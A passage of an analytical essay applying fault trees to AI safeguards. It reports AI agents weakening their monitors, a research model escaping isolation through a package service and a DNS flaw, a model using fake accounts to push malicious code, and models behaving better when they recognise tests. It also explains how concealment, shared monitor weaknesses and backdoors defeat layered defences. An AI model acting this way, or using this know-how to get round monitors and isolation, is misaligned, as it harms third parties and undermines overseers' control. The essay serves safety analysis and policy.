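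Grading by consequences is defensible because a government deciding whether to intervene needs to know what attackers can do, and an outside researcher usually can't see which layers failed. But the developer can see this, and could add it to the grade with little effort by replaying each reported jailbreak through every layer and recording which layers still catch it. A list of open findings with that record would show how many failures remain on each path today, including paths where no single finding looks serious.

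## Failure conditions shared by alignment methods and monitoring

A record of open jailbreaks helps a developer defend against people who misuse its model. Harm can also start with the model itself, for example when an AI agent fixing a company's software attacks another system without being asked. Classifiers that look for forbidden subjects may not flag the request to fix the software, so developers rely on a different set of layers.

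Developers use alignment training to give the model the aims and habits they want, and before release they test it for harmful tendencies that remain. Once the model is in use, a monitor checks its actions and people review the ones it flags. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also counts investigation after an incident as oversight, but that comes too late to prevent the harm.

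```
Agent completes a harmful action nobody asked for
└── AND
    ├── H: training leaves a harmful tendency
    ├── E: evaluations before release miss it
    └── OR
        ├── V: the monitor overlooks the action
        └── P: a person sees the alert but allows the action
```

The system has four layers, but its minimal cut sets, {H, E, V} and {H, E, P}, have order three. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger human review. Reviewers who see only what the monitor flags can't catch an action it misses. Human review would add a full layer only if reviewers also checked risky actions that the monitor had passed.

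If the four events are independent and each has a probability of 0.1 (an invented figure), the chance of harm is 19 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for four independent layers.

Those figures are for a single attempt. H and E are properties of the model, so every copy has the same fault. If the copies make many attempts, the monitor will eventually miss one, unless the developer withdraws the model after an earlier alert.

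### Concealment as a common cause

Suppose a model has a harmful tendency but behaves well whenever it recognises that it is in training or in a test. Training can correct only the behaviour that occurs during training, so the tendency survives, and the tests find nothing. This event, C (for concealment), causes both H and E. The minimal cut sets are then

- {C, V}
- {C, P}
- {H, E, V}
- {H, E, P}

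and the lowest order is two. If C has an invented probability of 0.02, the chance of harm rises from 19 to about 57 in 10,000.

The monitor still helps because it sees what the agent does while working. But *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If the monitor has the same concealed tendency and lets the action pass, C also causes V, and no person receives an alert. {C} is then a single point of failure, and the chance of harm is about 219 in 10,000. Two models can fail together even without a common aim. Yang's AI judges had none and often missed the same actions.

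An agent can also interfere with its monitor. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026) reports two such cases during coding tasks. In both, the agent that might cause harm also weakened a safeguard against it.

### Seven methods and seven conditions

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai looked for common causes within alignment training in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, published in October 2025. They compared seven methods, some in wide use and others mostly proposals:

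- human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely
- AI feedback, in which a model does the rating according to written rules
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty and alter it
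- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and a stronger one learns from the combined work

They then asked which of seven conditions would give each method a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Condition | Methods it threatens | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |
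| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour generally | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
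| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

The table gives cut sets if we assume that each condition always defeats the methods it threatens. This assumption overstates the danger. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest methods to add to the way companies already train models. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three, so under the same assumption a stack of these methods has five single points of failure.

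Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from those three, but they also have the greatest practical drawbacks. Iterated amplification would require a person to break down every task, and Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained that way. They expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

They see more immediate promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which they say would prevent almost all of the failures. The exception is unsafe generalisation, which threatens both methods, so the pair still has a single point of failure. Even all seven methods together would have a cut set of order two, because unsafe generalisation defeats every method except Scientist AI, and an unwillingness to pay keeps Scientist AI out of use.

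### How far to trust the table

Dung and Mai judged these entries from the design of each method and earlier research, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are doubtful. For example, they mark human feedback as safe from collusion between AI systems because its training signals come directly from people. But they also say the method uses a reward model, a separate AI model that learns to predict people's ratings. A reward model may be too simple to collude, but that would be a different reason for the entry. If the entry changed, the three cheap methods would share six conditions instead of five.

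The entry that marks debate as not failing under early deception is also optimistic. It is based on mathematical work showing that honest strategies can win under idealised assumptions. But if both debaters are copies of one deceptive model, neither may have a reason to expose the other. Although Dung and Mai list collusion as a separate condition, deception could make it much more likely, so "unclear" would be a fairer entry.

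The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text, the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both.

Two of the conditions also overlap. A model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere might be pretending to be aligned, or it might have learned habits that don't carry over. These could look the same from outside, so the table may list one failure under two names.

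Dung and Mai cite some experimental evidence for shared failures, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. It tested a backdoor, a trigger in the prompt that sets off bad behaviour. The backdoor survived training with human feedback, training on examples of good answers, and training against hostile prompts. The study shows that one hidden tendency can survive several methods. Because the researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, the study does not show how often such a tendency arises by itself.

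The doubtful entries don't undermine the paper's main advice, which is that researchers should often prefer a method that fails differently from existing ones over a more reliable method that fails in the same cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose an existing method fails 10% of the time. Adding a method that fails 5% of the time, and only in cases where the first also fails, leaves a joint failure rate of 5%, while adding one that fails 20% of the time, but independently, leaves 2%. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, in case a problem such as resistance to being shut down becomes serious.

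The comparison of alignment methods excludes testing and monitoring, but some of the same failure conditions affect those layers too. If checking a task is about as hard as doing it, the human reviewer has the same difficulty as the people who rated the model's answers in training. A model that pretends to be aligned can defeat both training and testing if it can tell when it is being tested.

### When a model recognises a test

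Concealment requires that a model has a harmful tendency, can recognise tests, and behaves better when it recognises one. Entering these as three separate events would raise the cut set {C, V} from order two to order four. But the strongest models now often suspect that they are in a test, so the higher order would indicate little extra safety.

On December 2, 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of runs, according to an AISI figure cited in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated in its written reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

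A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. To look for cases where the model did act on it, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review transcripts of its automated audits. A judge model then scored how far recognizing a test affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

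A substantive choice is not necessarily a safer one, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A fault tree requires that estimate. Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. If Mythos 5.2 always did this, its test results would be reliable even if it recognised every test.

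Further tests may add almost no evidence. In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of having a harmful tendency, each test would catch that tendency nine times in ten if the model didn't recognise the test, and a harmless model always passes. The last column below adds a 50% chance that a harmful model would recognise every test and behave well.

| Tests passed | Chance the model is harmful, if it can't recognise tests | With a 50% chance that it would recognise them all |
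|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | About 1 in 90 billion | 5.3% |

The chance in the last column never falls below about 5.3%, however many tests the model passes. Hiring a second team of testers doesn't help either if the model recognises their tests too.

Evaluation awareness also weakens other evidence. A monitor's catch rate on staged misbehaviour may not apply to real work, and comparisons between models become harder to interpret. UK AISI found sabotage-related behaviour in Anthropic's Mythos Preview that Opus 4.7 did not appear to share, but it limited its conclusions because of evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios. Opus 4.7 may well be safer, but better recognition of tests could produce the same result.

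Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model thinks the situation is a simulation. In a July 2026 cyber test, AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

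AISI then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, for reasons that didn't hold up. A model can therefore cause real harm while mistakenly believing it is in a test, and such a belief can also hide a tendency to cause harm. The belief doesn't fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model's reasoning about simulations.

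XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognized the evaluation. In the tree, better training makes H less likely, while better recognition makes E more likely.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings. Evaluators could then look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so, and alter the internal activity behind that recognition to see whether the model behaves worse. This would measure the effect that Cheema finds missing, but only if evaluators identify the right internal activity.

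### Why Anthropic still rates the risk low

In November 2026 Anthropic kept its misalignment risk rating for Mythos 5.2 at "low", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. The rating had been "very low" until August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

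In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them act unnoticed, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It considers severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment "very unlikely". It also expects its safeguards to stop most catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

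Anthropic bases its claim that undiscovered pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four kinds of evidence. It judges such misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models, and also based on its assessment of the current ones. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and also based on its review of the actual training. Combining these weaker judgements into "very unlikely" resembles the multiplication argument, and is sound only if the four judgements can't easily be wrong for the same reason.

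One shared reason for failure is that a model may recognize when it is being tested. This could make assessments of current models misleading, as well as any experience with earlier models that came from tests. The review of the training is less affected. Experience from ordinary use also helps, because if the monitoring works, it should eventually catch a model that behaves badly only outside tests.

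Anthropic is less confident about what would happen if the claim were wrong, and considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from undiscovered pervasive misalignment. In the tree, this is the protection left after H and E have happened, when either V or P alone is enough to cause the harm. The low risk rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that H is improbable.

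The August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The score on Anthropic's own measure has since risen to 43%. The rating may still be right, because it also depends on monitoring of real work and on the models' capabilities, but the test results should carry less weight in it than they did in August.

An outside review adds less independence when it relies on the developer's own report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that section's argument on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could find faults in the reasoning, but if a model recognised the tests behind the report as tests, the reviewers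 would be relying on the same misleading results as Anthropic.

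## Changes that remove single points of failure

Reviewers who can't rely on a developer's test results can still ask what would prevent the harm if one of the safeguards had already failed. Answering takes a list of cut sets but no failure rates. The test has four steps:

1. Fix the top event and list the minimal cut sets.
2. Merge any events that might share a cause, unless the developer has evidence that they fail separately.
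3. Assume that one serious event has happened. Delete it from every cut set, then delete any sets that are no longer minimal.
4. Record the conditional order and the failures that remain, then repeat step 3 with the next serious event.

For a hosted chatbot, the serious events are a universal jailbreak, a leak of the weights and a blind monitor, meaning one that has stopped noticing attackers without anyone realising. The running example gives these results:

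| Assumed event | Cut sets that remain | Conditional order | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak (J) | {W}, {M} | 1 | 10% |
| Leak of the weights (W) | No further failure needed | 0 | 100% |
| Blind monitor (M) | {W}, {J}, {R, I, O} | 1 | 2.2% |

Step 2 applies the FAA's burden of proof, so it also covers jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Merging R, I and O into one event reduces the cut set {R, I, O, M} from four events to two, the same order as {J, M}, and nobody has to discover J first.

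### OpenAI's published safeguards

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described its revised safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists four kinds: alignment training, isolation, classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It relies on alignment, classifiers and monitoring when employees use a model for real work, and on alignment, classifiers and investigations after public release.

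For the research stage, a sensible top event is that a model in training reaches the internet and harms someone outside. OpenAI believes alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm, so the analyst should assume it has failed. Isolation has three barriers: sandboxes that limit what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computers, and a boundary between the whole cluster and the internet.

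These barriers have shared weaknesses before. In July the model wrote files to Artifactory, an internal service for fetching software packages. Agents that were supposed to be separate used the files to leave each other messages, and the model reached the internet through the same service. In September an agent used a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Until OpenAI shows that no remaining service or setting affects all three barriers, step 2 merges them into one event. The smallest cut set then has order two and consists of a failure of isolation and a failure of monitoring.

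In September only the first of those failures happened. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a stricter target for the company's most urgent alerts. Staff were to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. Either this alert ranked lower or staff missed the target. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, so the same route now requires two failures. Its system now also pauses the work automatically when it detects a model on the internet.

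OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Output also halts if the system itself goes down, so an outage can't leave a model running unsupervised. This removes one event from the fault tree. It doesn't help when a monitor is blind, because Control Room keeps running and nobody tells it to stop anything.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages in the monitor: probes that read the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and human review. According to the August account, the probes check every token and pass on anything suspicious. If later stages receive only what earlier ones pass on, a miss at any stage loses the case, so the misses belong under an OR gate. If each of the four automated stages passed on 95% of the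 real cases it received (an invented figure), people would see about 81% of all real cases. The extra stages reduce false alarms and save computing power, but they don't catch what the probes missed. OpenAI also audits internal traffic, which could find some of those misses afterwards.

The table applies the serious events to all three stages.

| Stage | Assumed event | What still works | What remains unclear |
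|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Blind monitor | Isolation | Whether any service or setting still affects all three barriers |
| Employee use | Blind monitor | Alignment, classifiers, a check on risky coding actions | Whether that check misses the same actions as the monitor |
| Public use | Universal jailbreak | Investigations, vetted access | Whether investigations depend on the classifiers' flags |
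| Public use | Blind monitor | Alignment, classifiers | How often one jailbreak defeats both |
| Any | Leak of the weights | Refusals, until someone trains them out | How many separate failures a theft takes |

If step 2 merges the surviving layers in each row, the first four rows all have a conditional order of one. Evidence that those layers fail separately could raise that order to two or three. The leak's conditional order is zero, or one if the analyst counts the refusals.

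日本時事新聞's account gives response times for the research stage but no catch rates for any layer, so it can't settle the entries in the last column. The investigations look promising because they combine information from several accounts, which a jailbreak inside one conversation can't easily hide. OpenAI also tests its isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This test is demanding, but a model that wanted to escape might find a gap and not report it, so the test and the isolation could fail from the same cause.

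OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says more about theft, listing encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people, and detailed logs. Approval by several people should prevent a thief from succeeding by bribing one employee, but it doesn't help against a thief who finds a flaw in the software that enforces the approval, or who takes the weights from a computer that has already decrypted them.

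### Three changes to the running example

The same test can compare possible improvements. Suppose the developer of the chatbot can afford one of three changes, and that the invented failure probabilities are independent:

- a third classifier that the same jailbreak defeats, and that otherwise fails 1 time in 10 (X)
- vetted access, which admits only approved users and wrongly lets in 1 attacker in 5 (L)
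- removal of the dangerous knowledge from the model, with a 0.3 chance that an attacker restores it (G)

| Change | Minimal cut sets | Lowest order | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | {W}, {J, M}, {R, I, O, M} | 1 | 0.0031 |
| Third classifier | {W}, {J, M}, {R, I, O, X, M} | 1 | 0.00301 |
| Vetted access | {W}, {J, M, L}, {R, I, O, M, L} | 1 | 0.00142 |
| Knowledge removed | {W, G}, {J, M, G}, {R, I, O, M, G} | 2 | 0.00093 |

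The classifier lengthens only the cut set that was already the longest and least likely. Vetting adds a failure to both routes through the service and reduces the total risk by more than half. But someone with stolen weights never applies for access, so {W} accounts for about 70% of the remaining risk. Removing the knowledge from the model adds a failure to every route, because a stolen copy lacks that knowledge too.

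The results after a serious event are less one-sided. Each cell gives the conditional order, followed by the attacker's chance.

| Change | After a universal jailbreak | After a leak | With a blind monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third classifier | 1 (10%) | 0 (100%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| Vetted access | 1 (2.1%) | 0 (100%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Knowledge removed | 2 (3.0%) | 1 (30%) | 2 (0.7%) |

After a jailbreak, an attacker is less likely to succeed if users are vetted than if the knowledge has been removed from the model, even though vetting gives a lower cut-set order. Removal's advantage comes almost entirely from the case of a leak.

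It also depends on the invented 0.3. The open-weight example used 0.5 for the same event, and with that figure the total would be 0.00155, slightly worse than with vetting. The two changes give the same total at about 0.46. Experiments with filtered training data suggest that attackers find it hard to retrain a small model, but those experiments don't provide a figure for a large one.

Vetting works as calculated only if unapproved users can't reach any model that has the dangerous ability. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but only Mythos 5 is reserved for selected partners. A jailbreak that gets the full ability out of Fable 5, the public version, makes the partners' vetting irrelevant, and {J, M} keeps its order of two. The same condition applies to OpenAI's vetted programmes for cyber defence (Daybreak) and the life sciences (Rosalind).

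Developers may also relax the other layers for approved users, because a biologist with a legitimate project doesn't want constant refusals. If vetted users faced no refusals or classifiers, the cut sets would be {W} and {L, M}, with a total of 0.021, almost seven times the total without vetting. To break even, the vetting would have to admit no more than about 1 attacker in 50. Vetting therefore has to be much stricter if it replaces other layers than if it works alongside them.

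### What makes a layer different in kind

The classifier in the example adds so little protection because the attacker can defeat it by doing something they were going to do anyway. The developer can judge a proposed layer by asking what else an attacker would have to change to get past it.

A jailbreak changes the words of a conversation, so a layer that takes other inputs is more likely to keep working. An identity check, for example, depends on who is asking, and a monitor can examine a whole series of actions. OpenAI found this kind of monitoring necessary after incidents in which a model working on long tasks misbehaved. It paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to assess what outcome a sequence of actions was working toward. Probes read the model's internal activity instead of the text, but they are less certain to keep working because the jailbreak's words also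 shape that activity.

Training two classifiers on separate data makes them less likely to have the same gap. This is probably the weakest difference, since the same experts may use the same written policy to choose the examples for both datasets.

Attackers can't use persuasion to get past fixed rules. In Yang's tests, adding fixed rules to one AI judge helped more than adding a second judge, though part of that gain depends on keeping the rules secret from attackers.

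Human reviewers know things that no classifier learned from the developer's examples. They are also slow, as the September incident showed, and can judge only the cases that reach them. Sending them a random sample of conversations that no classifier flagged would make them more independent of the classifiers, although a small sample would miss most attackers.

Someone who has the model's weights can run it without any of these layers except knowledge removal. A check outside the company would remain. If firms that make DNA screen their customers' orders, that screening still works even when a jailbreak, a leak and a monitoring failure happen together. It belongs in a wider fault tree whose top event is harm to people, because the chatbot's tree ends when the attacker gets detailed help. In the wider tree, screening would add one more safeguard that has to fail on every route that needs ordered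 DNA, including routes through other companies' models.

### What the changes cost

The third classifier offers the least benefit relative to the harm it does to legitimate users. If it wrongly blocked 1 in 1,000 harmless requests on a service that handles 100 million a day (both figures are invented), it would refuse 100,000 legitimate requests a day to reduce the attacker's chance of success by about 3%. Halving the failure rate of the existing account monitoring would reduce that chance far more without adding a layer, though stricter monitoring would probably also suspend more innocent accounts.

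Vetting burdens fewer people, but it burdens each of them more. Students, independent researchers and staff at little-known institutions may have honest reasons for asking but no easy way to prove it. The developer must also pay reviewers and store identity documents, which are a target for theft.

Removing knowledge takes an ability away from everyone, including people working on vaccines. A developer could keep a second, complete model for vetted biologists. An attacker could target either model, so the totals for the public model (0.00093) and the complete one (0.00142) add up to 0.00235. The leak of the complete model is again a single point of failure, so the developer can't claim order two for the company as a whole. This arrangement is still safer than the original chatbot, and it may be the best one if biologists need the ability.

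OpenAI's changes to its research systems give some idea of how much computing power and time such changes take. In August it estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. By then it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The September fault led to another pause, from September 20 to October 1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. A smaller developer might find such delays harder to absorb, or might have less to protect.

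### Whether to require a minimum order

Aviation regulators ban designs in which a single failure can lead to catastrophe, and nuclear regulators require safety systems to survive one added failure. AI regulation has no clear equivalent. Jackson and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul all recommend risk assessments but leave most of the method undefined. The code of practice accompanying the EU law calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Without specifying how to model a risk, these rules can't set how many failures the model must contain.

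Companies' own frameworks use broader tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't deploy a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The test in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with safety margins. Either test could allow a single point of failure if OpenAI thought it unlikely enough to fail.

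The closest thing to a minimum cut-set order is a design rule in OpenAI's August account. The company said it had designed new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. This amounts to a minimum order of two for one top event at one company. A month later, one faulty DNS setting gave an agent limited internet access. OpenAI was still introducing the controls in August, so the incident is weak evidence against the rule, but it is a good reason to check such claims.

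The incident also shows that a single counterexample can refute a developer's claim to meet a required minimum order. If the developer says that the harm takes two separate failures and a tester causes it with one, the claim is wrong. A developer who instead estimates the risk at 0.3% can attribute the same result to bad luck. Another advantage of requiring a minimum order is that developers don't need to estimate probabilities, which nobody can do well for a skilled attacker. They also have to look for shared causes to show that the failures are separate.

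Touzet and colleagues support a rule of this general type. They surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates. They recommend the same for AI, but warn that strong guarantees are difficult because developers don't design a model's inner workings by hand. Requiring a minimum cut-set order is less demanding than guaranteeing how a model will behave, but the opacity of AI models still makes it hard to show that two layers built from them will fail separately.

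The most serious objection is that a company could comply without improving its safeguards. For example, it could split the leak of the weights into steps, which raises the leak's order without making theft any harder. It could also choose a top event that makes compliance easier. OpenAI's framework defines a severe harm as one with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If such a harm is the top event, the lowest order in the running example is already three.

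A regulator could close both gaps by specifying the top event and counting events as one until the company shows they are separate, as the FAA does. It would also have to exclude layers that almost always fail, such as a stolen model's refusals. It could do this crudely by counting a failure only if testers who assume the other failures have happened cause it in fewer than half of their attempts. This reintroduces a probability, but a modest test can check it.

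Even a well-written rule could favour the wrong improvement. If an attacker had an even chance of restoring the removed knowledge, removal would satisfy a rule requiring a minimum cut-set order of two and vetting would not, even though vetting would leave less risk. A regulator would have to check the total risk as well as the order to notice this.

Open-weight models might be unable to meet the rule, because one jailbreak or one round of retraining can be enough to cause the harm. A strict minimum would therefore ban the release of most open-weight models that have a dangerous ability. A government might want that result, but it should make that choice openly, after considering what researchers and small companies would lose and whether the same ability is already available elsewhere.

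Requiring developers to publish the test would be a better first step than requiring a particular score. For each dangerous ability, a developer would list the minimal cut sets and the conditional order after each of three events: a universal jailbreak, a leak and a monitoring failure. OpenAI has already committed to recording foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold, and these events are obvious candidates. In September, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. That documentation could include the list.

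Some details would help thieves or jailbreakers, so the full list might have to go to a regulator or outside assessors, with only the orders made public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and would have a secure place to work on site. Assessors with such access could check whether two classifiers learned from the same examples, or whether one administrator can still reach both the keys and the alarm. A minimum order of two could follow for hosted models once several developers had published comparable lists and assessors had found out how often the claimed orders were wrong.
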